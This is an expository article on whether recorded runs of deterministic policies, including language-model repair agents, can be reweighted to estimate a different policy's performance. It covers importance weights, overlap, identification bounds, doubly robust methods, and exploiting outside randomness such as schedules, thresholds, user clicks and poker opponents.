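# Can a deterministic agent's recorded run be reweighted into a stronger policy's result, or only bounded?

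## What is being asked of a recorded run?

Off-policy evaluation, a branch of statistics and machine learning, estimates how well one way of making decisions would perform, using records of decisions made in another way. For example, a streaming service wants to know whether a new recommendation system would suit its listeners better, and it has a log of what the current system recommended and what people then played. A hospital has years of treatment records and a proposed protocol that no doctor has yet followed. In both cases, the records contain outcomes only for the choices that were made. The difficulty is greatest when the recorded decision-maker always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, because even a very long record will then include no alternatives to that choice.

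### Policies and recorded runs

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probabilities of its next actions, from what the agent has seen so far. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy draws its action at random, with probabilities that may depend on the situation. A recorded run, or trajectory, is the sequence of observations, actions and numerical scores for how well things went in one execution. The logging policy produced the recorded runs, and the target policy is the one whose result somebody wants to know but did not record. Many authors call these the "behavior policy" and the "evaluation policy", as Douglas, Persson and Provost note in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026).

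*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on training software-repair agents, models a repair as a series of calls to tools that inspect files, edit them, run commands and run tests. The agent bases each call on information that includes the current files, the bug report, the conversation so far and the output of earlier calls. In a simplified version, the agent makes three choices, each between "edit" and "test", and receives a score between 0 and 1 at the end. Eight sequences are possible, and the record contains one of them, "edit, edit, edit", with a score of 0. The target policy would also have edited at the first step but would have tested at the second.

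That second step is the first divergence, the first step of a recorded run at which the target policy would have acted differently. Nothing after it is direct evidence about the target policy. If the agent had tested at that step, it would have seen a test report, and its third choice would have depended on what the report contained. The third edit in the record was made in a situation the target policy would never have reached. The target policy's run would have been edit-test-edit or edit-test-test, and the record has no score for either.

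Language model evaluations can often ignore this problem because they ask one question at a time. Each question stays the same whichever model answers it, so a benchmark can store every model's answers and look them up later. But an agent's action determines what it observes next, as Gonuguntla emphasizes in *The Replay Gap* (2026). In those experiments, a second language model took over a software repair 30% of the way through. Its next action differed from the recorded one in 74 to 77% of cases, compared with 6 to 35% when the original model continued. A different policy can therefore diverge early, and only a short stretch of a long record may be relevant to it.

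The question arises in recommender systems, medicine and games. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, report that large recommender systems often run deterministic policies because choosing at random among a huge number of items is inefficient and risky. In medicine, the obstacle to testing a policy directly is usually ethical or practical. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) relies on past records because its treatment policies cannot be trained by trial and error on intensive-care patients. Bowling, Johanson and colleagues (2008), in *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling*, note that it can take about 30,000 hands to tell professional from amateur play in one common form of poker, so they wanted to judge many strategies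 from hands played with a single one.

Language-model agents are the newest case. Developers often run them at temperature zero, where the model always picks the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability. They expect this to give a deterministic policy, but it does not always do so. Gonuguntla restarted recorded runs at this setting with the same model and the same history. In about half of the restarts, one model, served in a compressed number format, never departed from its record. Another model, served in a different format, departed from its record in more than 90% of restarts. Whether a policy is deterministic therefore depends on the system that serves the model as well as on the temperature setting, so it is worth checking before assuming it.

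### The average and the single run

"How would the other policy have done?" can mean two things. One is the policy's average value, which is its expected score over all tasks and all chance events. The other is the single-run counterfactual, which is what the target policy would have scored in this run with the same chance events. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021) illustrate the difference with patients in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*. If we ask whether future patients will do better under another treatment, we have to draw new patients and new chance events. If we ask whether a particular past patient would have survived under another treatment, we keep the patient and the chance events fixed and change only the policy. They observe that most work on off-policy evaluation has addressed the average.

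A bet on a coin toss shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an agent may bet on heads or decline. A winning bet scores 1, a losing bet scores 0, and declining scores 0.5. The logging policy always declines, and the target policy always bets. In the recorded run, the agent declines while the coin is in the air, and the coin lands heads.

The target policy's average value is 0.5, the same as declining earns. Its single-run counterfactual is 1, because the bet would have won with the coin landing as it did. Had the coin landed tails, the counterfactual would have been 0, so it never equals the average value. Nobody can tell from the average alone whether this agent missed a win, and a missed win is no reason to recommend the bet next time.

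Single-run counterfactuals are still connected to the target policy's average value. Over many coin tosses, the ones and zeros average 0.5. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) prove more generally that averaging the single-run counterfactuals over the logging policy's runs gives the target policy's average value. That average doesn't determine the single-run answers, because many different sets of answers have the same mean.

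Philosophers call this example Morgenbesser's coin and have argued over it for decades. Goodsell (2021) recounts its history in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*. Morgenbesser thought it obvious that you would have won if you had bet. Michael Slote, who reported the remark in 1978, replied that a random coin might have landed differently if you had. Goodsell sides with Slote, using a puzzle about infinitely many isolated coins that all happen to land heads. It seems right to say that any one of them would still have landed heads if the rest had come up mixed, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. But the rest come up mixed exactly when the whole collection does. If the judgement holds for every coin, then they would all have landed heads in a collection with infinitely many tails, which is a contradiction.

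The single-run counterfactual is defined to keep the chance events as they were, which settles this in Morgenbesser's favor. This rule is easy to apply to the coin, because the toss is on the record and betting would not have changed it. It is harder to apply to the repair agent, which never ran the test. If that test sometimes fails at random, "the same chance events" includes a random draw that never happened. Oberst and Sontag show that even complete knowledge of an environment's probabilities can leave such questions open, because different causal models can give all the same probabilities but imply different outcomes for an individual run.

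If the repair agent's environment and both policies are deterministic, the target policy has only one possible score on this bug. That score is both its average on the bug and its single-run counterfactual, but its average over a thousand bugs is still a separate quantity.

### A named policy or just a better one

"Stronger" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it refers to a specific policy, such as a particular newer model, that anyone with access can query. An evaluator can give that policy the recorded history up to some step and see what it would do there, which is how they would learn that the target policy tests at the second step. Bowling and colleagues need this kind of access because their poker estimates require full knowledge of both the strategy played and the strategy being evaluated.

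At other times people have no particular policy in mind. "A better agent would have fixed this bug" may well be true, but it doesn't specify an agent that anyone could query or run, so nobody can find where that agent would first diverge from the recorded run. People can only make an assumption about scores, perhaps that the better policy's average value is at least as high as the logging policy's.

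Douglas and colleagues study a milder version of this problem, in which a firm must collect its data before it knows which candidate systems it will want to evaluate. They show that if the firm also knows nothing about which actions work best, choosing actions uniformly at random minimizes the worst-case error. Once a candidate exists, however, the firm can check what it would have recommended, which is impossible for a better policy that is never specified.

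Even when the policy is named, "stronger" has to be tied to a task and a budget. In one of Gonuguntla's batches, the larger model used up its 50 steps without submitting a repair on 24 of 30 tasks, and the smaller model did the same on 17. Gonuguntla notes that this may not generalize, but it is a reason not to assume that a "stronger" policy would have done better in a particular run.

### Reweighting, running and bounding

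Reweighting, the first of three ways to answer the question, uses the record alone. Suppose the logging policy had been stochastic and had tested at the second step in a quarter of its runs and edited in the rest. The target policy tests there in half its runs, and the two policies agree everywhere else. Runs with a test are half as common in the record as they would be under the target policy, so each counts double. Each run with an edit at that step counts two-thirds, which is 0.5 divided by 0.75. These factors, called importance weights, are the probability of the recorded actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. The method needs overlap, meaning that the logging policy gives positive probability to every action the target policy might take. A deterministic logging policy fails that condition wherever the target policy might act differently,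 because the record contains no runs with the other action to reweight.

Another way is to run the target policy, either from the start or from a fork, which means restoring the environment at a recorded step and letting the policy continue live from there. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) lists several systems that do this for language-model agents, some by re-executing the recorded actions up to the chosen step and others by resuming from a checkpoint. Restoring an earlier state is often possible in software, but not with hospital patients.

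The remaining way is to bound the result by finding the lowest and highest values that the record and the stated assumptions allow. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) points out that such bounds can stay valid where missing overlap makes a single estimate impossible. For the repair agent, the bounds are easy to find but not much use, because without further assumptions they only place the target policy's score on this bug between 0 and 1.

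Whether more data would help depends on whether the quantity is identified, meaning that the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes its value. If it is, unlimited data would reveal it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the idea to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that you knew the probability distribution of the observations perfectly and asking what you still couldn't work out. Whatever remains is an identification problem, and in Manski's account only better data, not more data, can reduce it.

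*Statistical Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2009) gives an example in which a tenth of the patients in a study disappear before anyone learns whether they survived, and 80% of the others survive. The overall survival rate is 72% (0.9 × 80%) if every missing patient died and 82% if they all lived. The range from 72% to 82% is an identification interval, which is the set of values that would still be compatible with the data and the assumptions if the data were unlimited.

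A confidence interval instead accounts for the data being a finite sample. If the study enrolled 1,000 patients and could follow 900, the usual 95% confidence interval around the 80% extends about 2.6 percentage points each way. With 100,000 patients and the same share lost, it extends about a quarter of a point. The range from 72% to 82% stays ten points wide, because its width is the share of patients lost.

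The repair agent is a purer case of the same thing. If its environment is deterministic, a thousand recordings of the agent on this bug will all contain the same three edits and a score of 0. They establish the logging policy's score with certainty, but the identification interval for the target policy's score still runs from 0 to 1, as it did after the first recording.

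## Why does reweighting fail when the logging policy is deterministic?

The importance weights in the earlier example, 2 for a run with a test and two-thirds for a run without one, are a special case of a formula for whole runs. One step in deriving that formula fails if the logging policy is deterministic.

### Where the weights come from

In any run the environment and the policy take turns, so the probability of the whole run is a product of environment terms and policy terms. For the three-step repair task under the target policy π, it is

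P_π(run) = e₁ · π(a₁ | h₁) · e₂ · π(a₂ | h₂) · e₃ · π(a₃ | h₃) · e₄

Here a₂ is the action at the second step, h₂ is everything the agent has seen by then, and π(a₂ | h₂) is the probability that the target policy takes a₂ after h₂. Each e is the probability of what the environment does next, such as the output of a tool call or the final score, given everything so far. The formula for the logging policy μ replaces π with μ but keeps the same e terms, because the environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it.

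If we divide the run's probability under π by its probability under μ, the environment terms cancel and only the action probabilities remain:

w = [π(a₁ | h₁) / μ(a₁ | h₁)] × [π(a₂ | h₂) / μ(a₂ | h₂)] × [π(a₃ | h₃) / μ(a₃ | h₃)]

This is the importance weight of the run. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for agents that browse websites or run code. Because of the cancellation, the evaluator doesn't need to know how often a test fails or what a web page will return, only the probabilities that the two policies gave to the recorded actions.

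The target policy's average value is the sum of P_π(run) × score over all possible runs. If we multiply and divide each term by P_μ(run), we get the sum of P_μ(run) × w × score. That is the average of w × score over runs from the logging policy, so we can estimate it from the record.

The derivation multiplies and divides by P_μ(run), so it needs overlap, meaning that the logging policy can produce every run the target policy can. If the logging policy cannot produce one of those runs, P_μ(run) is zero and the run's weight is undefined. The run also never appears in the record, so the average leaves it out.

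McGill University's *Off-Policy Learning* lecture slides calculate the average of the ratio π/μ under the logging policy at a single step. This average is the sum over actions of μ × (π/μ), which is the sum of π, or 1. But if the logging policy never takes some of the target policy's actions, the sum leaves out the probability of those actions and comes to less than 1.

Overlap constrains only the logging policy, so the target policy can be deterministic. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026), which develops methods for monitoring several policies as data arrive, allows deterministic targets but excludes logging policies that give zero probability to an action a target would take. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies deterministic targets with a stochastic logging policy, where the difficulty is noise, which more data reduces.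 When the logging policy is deterministic, as in the work of Tanaka and colleagues, the weights don't identify the target policy's result, even with more data.

A policy that chooses partly at random can also fail the condition. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, analyzes a sampler that draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a restricted set. Weighting corrects exactly for the tokens in the set but recovers nothing about those outside it. For whole runs, the correction fails if the restriction removes any token the target policy might have used.

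Even with full overlap, reweighting estimates only the target policy's average value. A weight of 2 makes a run count twice in that average, but it doesn't predict what the target policy would have scored in that run.

### What the estimators return for the repair agent

In the recorded run, the agent edited three times and scored 0. Each step's ratio is the target policy's probability of editing divided by the logging policy's, which is always 1. The target policy also edits at the first step, so the first ratio is 1. It would have tested at the second step, so the second ratio is 0. The run's weight is the product of the ratios, so it is 0 regardless of the third step.

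The plain estimate averages weight times score over the recorded runs, so it is 0. It would still be 0 if the three edits had fixed the bug and scored 1, so it doesn't depend on how good the target policy is. If the developers had scored failures as −1 and successes as 0, the estimate would also be 0, but that would mean the target policy always succeeds. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) saw this problem in practice in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. When they shifted the scores in one experiment from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, the policies they trained with plain weighting got much worse.

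A common alternative, the self-normalized estimate, divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. For the repair agent, this gives 0/0. One textbook convention sets 0/0 to 0, which hides the problem.

Suppose instead that the target policy edits at the second step in half its runs, that it always makes a third edit after two, and that the recorded run scored 0.8. The recorded run then has a weight of 0.5. The plain estimate is 0.4, which is right only if the other half of the target policy's runs, those with a test, would score 0. The self-normalized estimate is 0.8, which is right only if those runs would also average 0.8. The record contains no evidence for either assumption.

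Under deterministic logging, a run's weight is the probability that the target policy would have repeated the recorded actions, so it never exceeds 1. If scores are not negative, the plain estimate cannot exceed the logging policy's average score, and so cannot show that the target policy is stronger. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove a version of this for translation systems. The policy that repeats every logged translation with certainty, including the bad ones, gets the highest plain estimate. Even a perfect policy would get a lower estimate than the logging system if it chose different translations.

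Self-normalizing removes this ceiling, but the estimate can then be high even for a weak policy. Lawrence and colleagues show that it reaches its maximum for any policy that puts weight on some of the best-scoring logged outputs and none on the rest. Suppose the record covers two bugs, with scores of 1 and 0.2. A target policy that repeats the recorded run on the first bug and departs from it on the second gets an estimate of 1, even if it always fails on the second bug, because that bug drops out of both totals.

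When a task awards points along the way, a variant called per-reward weighting can preserve some of them. According to McGill University's slides, it multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the step that earned it. If the repair agent had earned 0.2 for its first edit, those points would keep a weight of 1 because the target policy would have made the same edit, whereas whole-run weighting would give them a weight of 0. Anything the agent earned from the first divergence on still gets a weight of 0. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same step-by-step formula for assistants that decide when to offer help, and also warns that it cannot identify actions outside the support of a deterministic log.

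### Two worlds with the same record

Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) show in *Exploration Scavenging* that no cleverer formula can solve this problem, at least without further assumptions. In their first case, the logging policy always takes action 1 and the target policy always takes action 2, which they say makes evaluation "hopeless". Their main proof concerns a less obvious case, in which the logging policy takes every action often.

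In each round the agent sees either a 0 or a 1, with equal probability, and must choose action 0 or action 1. The logging policy chooses the action that matches what it sees. The target policy chooses the opposite. There are two possible worlds, A and B, with these scores:

| The agent sees | Action | Who takes it | Score in world A | Score in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Logging policy | 0 | 0 |
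| 0 | 1 | Target policy | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Target policy | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Logging policy | 1 | 1 |

The logging policy produces only the top and bottom rows, and each of those rows has the same score in both worlds. However long it runs, its record is therefore a mixture of "saw 0, chose 0, scored 0" and "saw 1, chose 1, scored 1" in either world. Yet the target policy has a value of 0 in world A and 1 in world B.

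Any method that uses only the record has the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 0 is wrong by 1 in world B, and an estimate of 1 is wrong by 1 in world A. Estimating 0.5 minimizes the worst-case error, but is still wrong by half the scale in both worlds.

Overlap requires that, in each situation, the logging policy sometimes takes the action the target policy would take. It isn't enough for every action to appear often in the log. Here the logging policy takes each action in half of the rounds, and action 1 averages 1 while action 0 averages 0. Combining those averages for a target policy that also uses each action half the time gives an estimate of 0.5, which is wrong in both worlds. Langford and colleagues prove that frequent use is enough when the logging policy chooses without regard to the current situation, but that result doesn't cover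 an agent that reads a bug report before acting.

The same construction works for a run with several steps. Suppose the repair agent's environment has two possible versions. In both, three edits in a row score 0. Every run that begins with an edit and then a test scores 0 in version A and 1 in version B. The logging policy never tests, so it leaves the same record in both versions, even though the target policy scores 0 in A and 1 in B.

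The three-step example extends to a run of any length. We can keep everything before the first divergence and everything along the recorded path, and change only what follows the action that the logging policy never took.

Because these environments are deterministic, the proof also applies to the single-run counterfactual. On this bug, the target policy would have scored 0 in one version and 1 in the other, and the record is compatible with both. So we can't determine the average or the outcome of this particular run from the record alone.

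### How large the error is

Sachdeva and colleagues derive the average error of the plain estimate for tasks with a single decision. For a situation x, let U(x) be the set of actions that the logging policy never takes there, and let δ(x, a) be the average score of action a in that situation. Then

bias = − average over x of [ sum over a in U(x) of π(a | x) · δ(x, a) ]

For each action the logging policy takes, the logging probability cancels with the denominator of the weight, so the action makes its correct contribution of π(a | x) · δ(x, a) to the expected estimate. The actions in U(x) contribute nothing, so the bias is the negative of what they should have contributed.

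In Langford and colleagues' example, the plain estimate is 0 in both worlds, but its bias is 0 in world A and −1 in world B. The evaluator therefore can't correct for the bias without the scores of the unsupported actions, which are what the evaluator was trying to find out.

Evaluators can, however, measure how often the target policy would take such actions. Sachdeva and colleagues define the support divergence as the average probability that the target policy gives to actions in U(x). They prove that the support divergence and the average importance weight add up to 1, so evaluators can check for it by measuring how far the average weight falls below 1. The shortfall in the McGill calculation is the support divergence.

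Tanaka and colleagues give an example in which a website can show three items in six orders. The logging policy always shows the same order, and the target policy shows that order 10% of the time. The weight for that order is 0.1, and the other five weights are undefined because the logging policy never shows those orders. The average weight is therefore 0.1 and the support divergence is 0.9, so the record covers a tenth of what the target policy would do.

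The argument also applies to whole runs. One minus the average weight is then the probability that the target policy, at some point in its run, takes an action that the logging policy would never take after the same history. For the repair agent, this probability is 1.

More data makes the average weight more precise but doesn't reduce the support divergence, so the estimate converges to the wrong value. Sachdeva and colleagues show how this can mislead someone choosing between policies. Suppose scores run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time and each of them scores −1, they account for −0.6 of its value. Plain weighting leaves that part out, so it estimates the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one, and an evaluator may pick the bad policy even with infinite data.

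Clipping and other ways of controlling variance don't help either. They address large weights and noisy averages, which are typical problems with stochastic logging policies. Clipping caps very large weights so that a few unusual runs can't dominate an average, but under deterministic logging no weight is larger than 1. The repair agent's estimate also has no variance to reduce, because every recording gives exactly 0.

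Another response is to drop the cases without overlap. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that this can steady an estimate but usually changes the population it describes. The steadier estimate is little help if the unsupported cases are the ones of interest, as they are for anyone asking what a stronger policy would have done differently. Sachdeva and colleagues consider changing the target policy instead, by forbidding unsupported actions and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With a deterministic logging policy, the only action left in each situation is the recorded one, so the altered target policy is just the logging policy, whose value is already known.

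### Can a model fill the gap?

A fitted model can always produce a number. An evaluator trains it on the record to predict scores from situations and actions, then uses it to predict scores for the target policy's actions. The doubly robust estimate combines such a model with importance weights. It starts from the model's average prediction for the target policy and adds a correction, the weight of each recorded action times the model's error in predicting its score. It is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the weights or the model is right.

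Where the logging policy never acts as the target policy would, the recorded data can't correct a model's prediction of the target policy's score. Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.6 on the repair agent's bug. The recorded run has a weight of 0, so the correction is 0 however badly the model mispredicted that run, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.6. Sachdeva and colleagues split the formula into supported and unsupported actions and show that, in general, the estimate for unsupported actions is the model's prediction.

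That prediction depends on assumptions which the record cannot check. In the example with two worlds, here are four rules that someone might fit to the log:

- The score equals the action.
- The score equals the number the agent sees.
- The score is 1 only if both are 1.
- The score is 1 if either is 1.

Each of these fits every recorded round perfectly, but they predict average scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1 for the target policy. Testing them on a held-out part of the log wouldn't distinguish them, because the logging policy produced that part too.

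*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) says that existing data alone generally cannot remove the bias when much of the target policy's behavior is unsupported, except when the data are enough to learn how every action is scored. The paper assumes that an action's score is a weighted sum of features of the situation, plus noise. If the log contains the action in enough varied situations, the evaluator can estimate the weights and use them to calculate the action's average score in situations where the logging policy never took it. This avoids the two-worlds proof because the assumption rules out most pairs of worlds. But the assumption has to be correct, and because each action has its own weights, the score of an action that the logging policy never took in any situation remains unknown.

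Lawrence and colleagues reach a seemingly more optimistic conclusion, that doubly robust methods make it possible to learn from deterministic logs. They cite experiments from *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017), in which a German-to-English system translated TED talks, a kind of text it had not trained on. The log recorded each translation and its score. Training on this log with self-normalized weights alone raised the system's test score on BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation, by 0.67 points. Adding a reward model increased the gain to 2.02 points in the best version, nearly the 2.09 that the corresponding method achieved with a stochastic log.

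This is good evidence that a reward model can generalize from logged translations to unlogged ones. It is weaker evidence that anyone can evaluate a policy from a deterministic log, because the scores showing the improvement came from outside the log. The researchers got them by running the new system on test sentences and comparing its output with reference translations. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* acknowledges that some sampling bias is unavoidable when logging is deterministic.

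In Sachdeva and colleagues' first experiments, the doubly robust method was among the best, even with many unsupported actions. They then made the reward model worse by training it on fewer and fewer of the input features, and the resulting policies performed substantially worse. They point out that the method has no safeguard against this kind of error. A learned simulator of the environment, such as the one Liu and colleagues propose for language-model agents, has the same problem. For the repair agent, it would have to generate a test report after being trained only on the results of edits.

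### Can smoothing create overlap?

Even at temperature zero, a language model assigns probabilities to actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose that at the second step it gave 0.75 to editing and 0.25 to testing. An evaluator might use these as the logging probabilities, which would make overlap seem to hold even though the agent would never choose testing at that step.

But the agent did not act on those probabilities. It edited every time, so the record contains none of the tests that a policy with a 25% chance of testing would have made. If the target policy always tests at that step, its ratio for the recorded edit is 0/0.75, which is 0, the same as without smoothing.

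If the target policy tests only half the time, smoothing makes matters worse. It raises the run's weight from the true value of 0.5 to 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. With the same recorded score of 0.8, the plain estimate rises from 0.4 to about 0.53, although the record contains no new information about testing. Smoothing also makes the overlap check misleading. The true average weight of 0.5 correctly shows that half of the target policy's runs are missing from the record, but the smoothed average suggests that only a third are.

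An evaluator could also smooth the target policy, perhaps by pretending that it edits at the second step 5% of the time. This changes the self-normalized estimate for the original run from 0/0 to 0, the score of the three edits. The estimate would be the same at 1% or 50%, because the calculation assigns the logging policy's result to the target policy.

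## Can randomness from elsewhere stand in for the policy's own?

Smoothing adds randomness only to the analysis, not to the recorded run. Real randomness can come from outside the policy, such as from the order in which tasks arrive or the people who respond to its actions. Under the right assumptions, an evaluator can use this randomness to reweight a deterministic log.

### Schedules that ignore the task

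Suppose a simpler repair agent makes one choice per bug, to edit or to test. It edits on odd-numbered bugs and tests on even-numbered ones, whatever the bug report contains. Half the bugs are crashes, half are wrong outputs, and they arrive in random order. After 400 bugs, the log might look like this:

| Kind of bug | Action | Bugs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Edit | 100 | 30 |
| Crash | Test | 100 | 70 |
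| Wrong output | Edit | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong output | Test | 100 | 40 |

The agent's average score is 0.5. The target policy reads the report, tests on crashes and edits on wrong outputs. To estimate its value, Langford and colleagues keep the rounds in which the target would have taken the recorded action, and divide each score by the number of times the agent took that action in the whole log. The sum here is 70/200 + 60/200, or 0.65. This gives each matching round a weight of 2, the importance weight it would have if the agent had chosen its action by tossing a fair coin.

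This works because the schedule ignores the bugs, so the 200 bugs on which the agent tested are a fair sample of all the bugs. The randomness comes from the order of arrival. The method assumes that the agent's choice doesn't depend on the current bug and that all the bugs come from the same distribution. The choice may depend on earlier results. With k actions, T rounds and T(a) uses of action a, Langford and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

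sum over actions a of √( 2 ln(2kT/δ) / T(a) )

For the 400 bugs, this bound at 95% confidence is 0.64, which is too wide to be useful, although the ordinary standard error is only about 0.05. With 500,000 uses of each action, the bound falls to about 0.02.

Few useful agents ignore the task, but a schedule for choosing between agents can. If a company rotates among several deterministic policies, each may read the bug report as long as the rotation doesn't depend on it. If "edit" in the table becomes "agent A" and "test" becomes "agent B", the same calculation estimates the value of a dispatcher that sends crashes to B and wrong outputs to A. The dispatcher scores 0.65, while A averages 0.45 and B 0.55, so in this example a deterministic log identifies the value of a stronger policy. The method also works for agents that take many steps, because the "action" is then a whole run by A or B.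 But it can't evaluate an agent that does something neither A nor B would do, or one that follows A until after the two have diverged and then switches to B.

Companies more often replace one policy with another than rotate several. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, treat the resulting sequence of policies as a single random policy. If a system always shows one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday, to equal numbers of similar visitors, the weighted estimate has the same expected value as if the system had chosen between them at random. The evaluator doesn't need to know the old policies, because a model fitted to the log can estimate how often each action occurred in each kind of situation, and these frequencies replace the logging probabilities.

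To avoid enormous weights, Strehl and colleagues divide each score by the logged action's frequency in similar situations, or by a chosen floor if the frequency is lower. If the floor is 5% and an action occurred in only 2% of similar situations, the estimate includes 40% of that action's value. With accurate frequencies and no negative scores, the expected estimate is therefore never above the target policy's true value, but it can be far below it. The method can miss a very good policy whose actions are rare in the log.

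The tasks must also stay the same when the policy changes. If a company replaced A with B just as the easy bugs ran out, the estimate would attribute the effect of the harder bugs to B. The proof also assumes that the policies don't depend on the data used for evaluation. That excludes the common practice of training February's agent on January's log and then evaluating new candidates on both months.

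Langford and colleagues tried their approach on Yahoo's advertising log even though Yahoo's system did take the web page into account. They estimated that reordering the advertisements by past click rate would bring 1.086 clicks for every click under the existing order, but that a random order would bring 1.016. Either Yahoo's ordering was no better than chance or the estimates were too high, and we can't tell which from the log alone.

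### Cases close to a threshold

Many deterministic policies calculate a number and compare it with a threshold. Suppose the repair agent estimates the risk that an edit will break something, tests if the risk is above 0.5, and edits otherwise. Bugs with risks of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike, but the agent edits on the first and tests on the second. Comparing the results of runs just above and just below the threshold shows what testing adds for bugs like these. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

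Narita, Okumura and colleagues extend the idea to several actions and many input variables in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2023). For each recorded case, they calculate how often the logging policy would choose each action if the input were slightly different. A deterministic policy's choice varies across these altered inputs only when the recorded input is near a boundary, and a regression on the cases near a boundary estimates the difference in score between the actions. The evaluator must be able to query the logging policy on the altered inputs, but doesn't have to carry out the actions it chooses.

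To evaluate a whole policy, they multiply this difference by the extra share of cases in which the target takes the action, then add the result to the logging policy's average. Suppose the agent averages 0.60 and tests on half its bugs, testing adds 0.15 near the threshold, and the target always tests. The estimate for the target is 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.675.

That calculation assumes that testing adds 0.15 on every bug, including those with almost no risk. In general, the method assumes that the average difference between any two actions is the same in every situation. If that were true, one action would be best everywhere, and no policy could gain anything by reading the bug report. The assumption therefore rules out most of the ways one agent could be stronger than another. Narita and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into groups and assuming a constant difference only within each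 group. Each group would then need its own cases near a boundary, and they leave how to find such groups to future work.

In a simulation with 50,000 cases and deterministic logging and target policies, the method had a typical error of about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a linear regression. But the simulated differences between actions were constant, so the simulation didn't test the main assumption. In another simulation, the logging policy chose at random in 1% of cases. Those 500 cases alone gave a typical error of 0.118, and adding the cases near the boundaries reduced it only to about 0.113.

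They also applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered a coupon to the 80% of customers with the highest predicted response. Customers offered the coupon spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending. Near the threshold, the offer increased spending by an estimated 35% to 92% of the average, depending on how close customers had to be to be included. The standard errors were large, from 21 to 59 percentage points. Narita and colleagues note that without the constant-difference assumption, this result applies only to customers at the threshold. It supports offering the coupon to slightly more people, but is little evidence about a very different policy.

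### Users who don't always click the same thing

Tanaka and colleagues use randomness in how users respond. In their three-item example, the recorded order never changes, but users don't always click the same item. They click the three items with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in that order. Averaged over the orders that the target policy would show, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.39 and 0.48. Dividing the target's probabilities by the recorded ones gives weights of about 0.69, 0.78 and 2.4. A purchase that follows a click on the third item counts 2.4 times, because users would click that item 2.4 times as often under the target policy.

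The estimate is unbiased if the click probabilities are correct and two assumptions hold. First, any item that users might click under the target policy must have some chance of a click under the logging policy, so the target can't add items that the website never showed that user. Second, what users do after a click must depend only on the user and the item, not on the rest of the ranking.

In simulations where every ranking contained all six items, the method had much lower error than weighting whole rankings or individual positions, and violating the assumption about what happens after a click raised its error only slightly. Tanaka and colleagues then tested it on real viewing data from the video app Kuaishou, with simulated clicks and rankings that had room for six of ten videos. When the logging and target policies were both deterministic, the method still did better than the alternatives,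 but it was noticeably biased because the target policy could show videos that the logging policy had left out.

Finding the click probabilities is harder. The figure of 0.48 for the third item includes clicks in orders that the website never showed this user. Tanaka and colleagues estimate such figures with a neural network trained on the log, and they prove that errors in the resulting weights bias the final estimate. The log still has no evidence of how this user would respond to those other orders, so the method relies on a model of clicks instead. This may be reasonable, since other users saw other orders and position may affect clicking similarly for everyone. But the paper's conclusion that deterministic logs now allow reliable evaluation depends on the accuracy of that model.

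### Opponents who can't see the cards

In poker, a player's private cards affect the player's own bets, but the opponents see only the bets. A small game shows how this helps. The player and one opponent each put in one chip. The opponent always has a middle card, and the player receives a high or a low card with equal probability. If the player checks, whoever has the higher card wins one chip from the other. If the player bets another chip, the opponent can fold and lose one chip, or call, and then whoever has the higher card wins two.

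The logging policy bets with the high card and checks with the low one. The target policy always bets. In ten recorded hands, the player holds each card five times. The opponent folds to three of the five bets and calls two.

Ordinary reweighting gives the five bets a weight of 1 and the five checks a weight of 0. The estimate is (3 × 1 + 2 × 2)/10, or 0.7 chips per hand, which is too high because it leaves out the target's bets with the low card.

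Bowling and colleagues use the fact that the opponent would have responded the same way whichever card the player held, so each recorded bet is evidence about both cards. After a fold, the player wins 1 with either card, for a total of 2. After a call, the player wins 2 with the high card and loses 2 with the low card, for a total of 0. The estimate becomes (3 × 2 + 2 × 0)/10, or 0.6. The logging policy averaged 0.2, so this deterministic log shows that the target is stronger.

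For any card the player might have held, the weight is

probability that the target makes the recorded bets with that card ÷ total, over all cards, of the probability that the logging policy makes them

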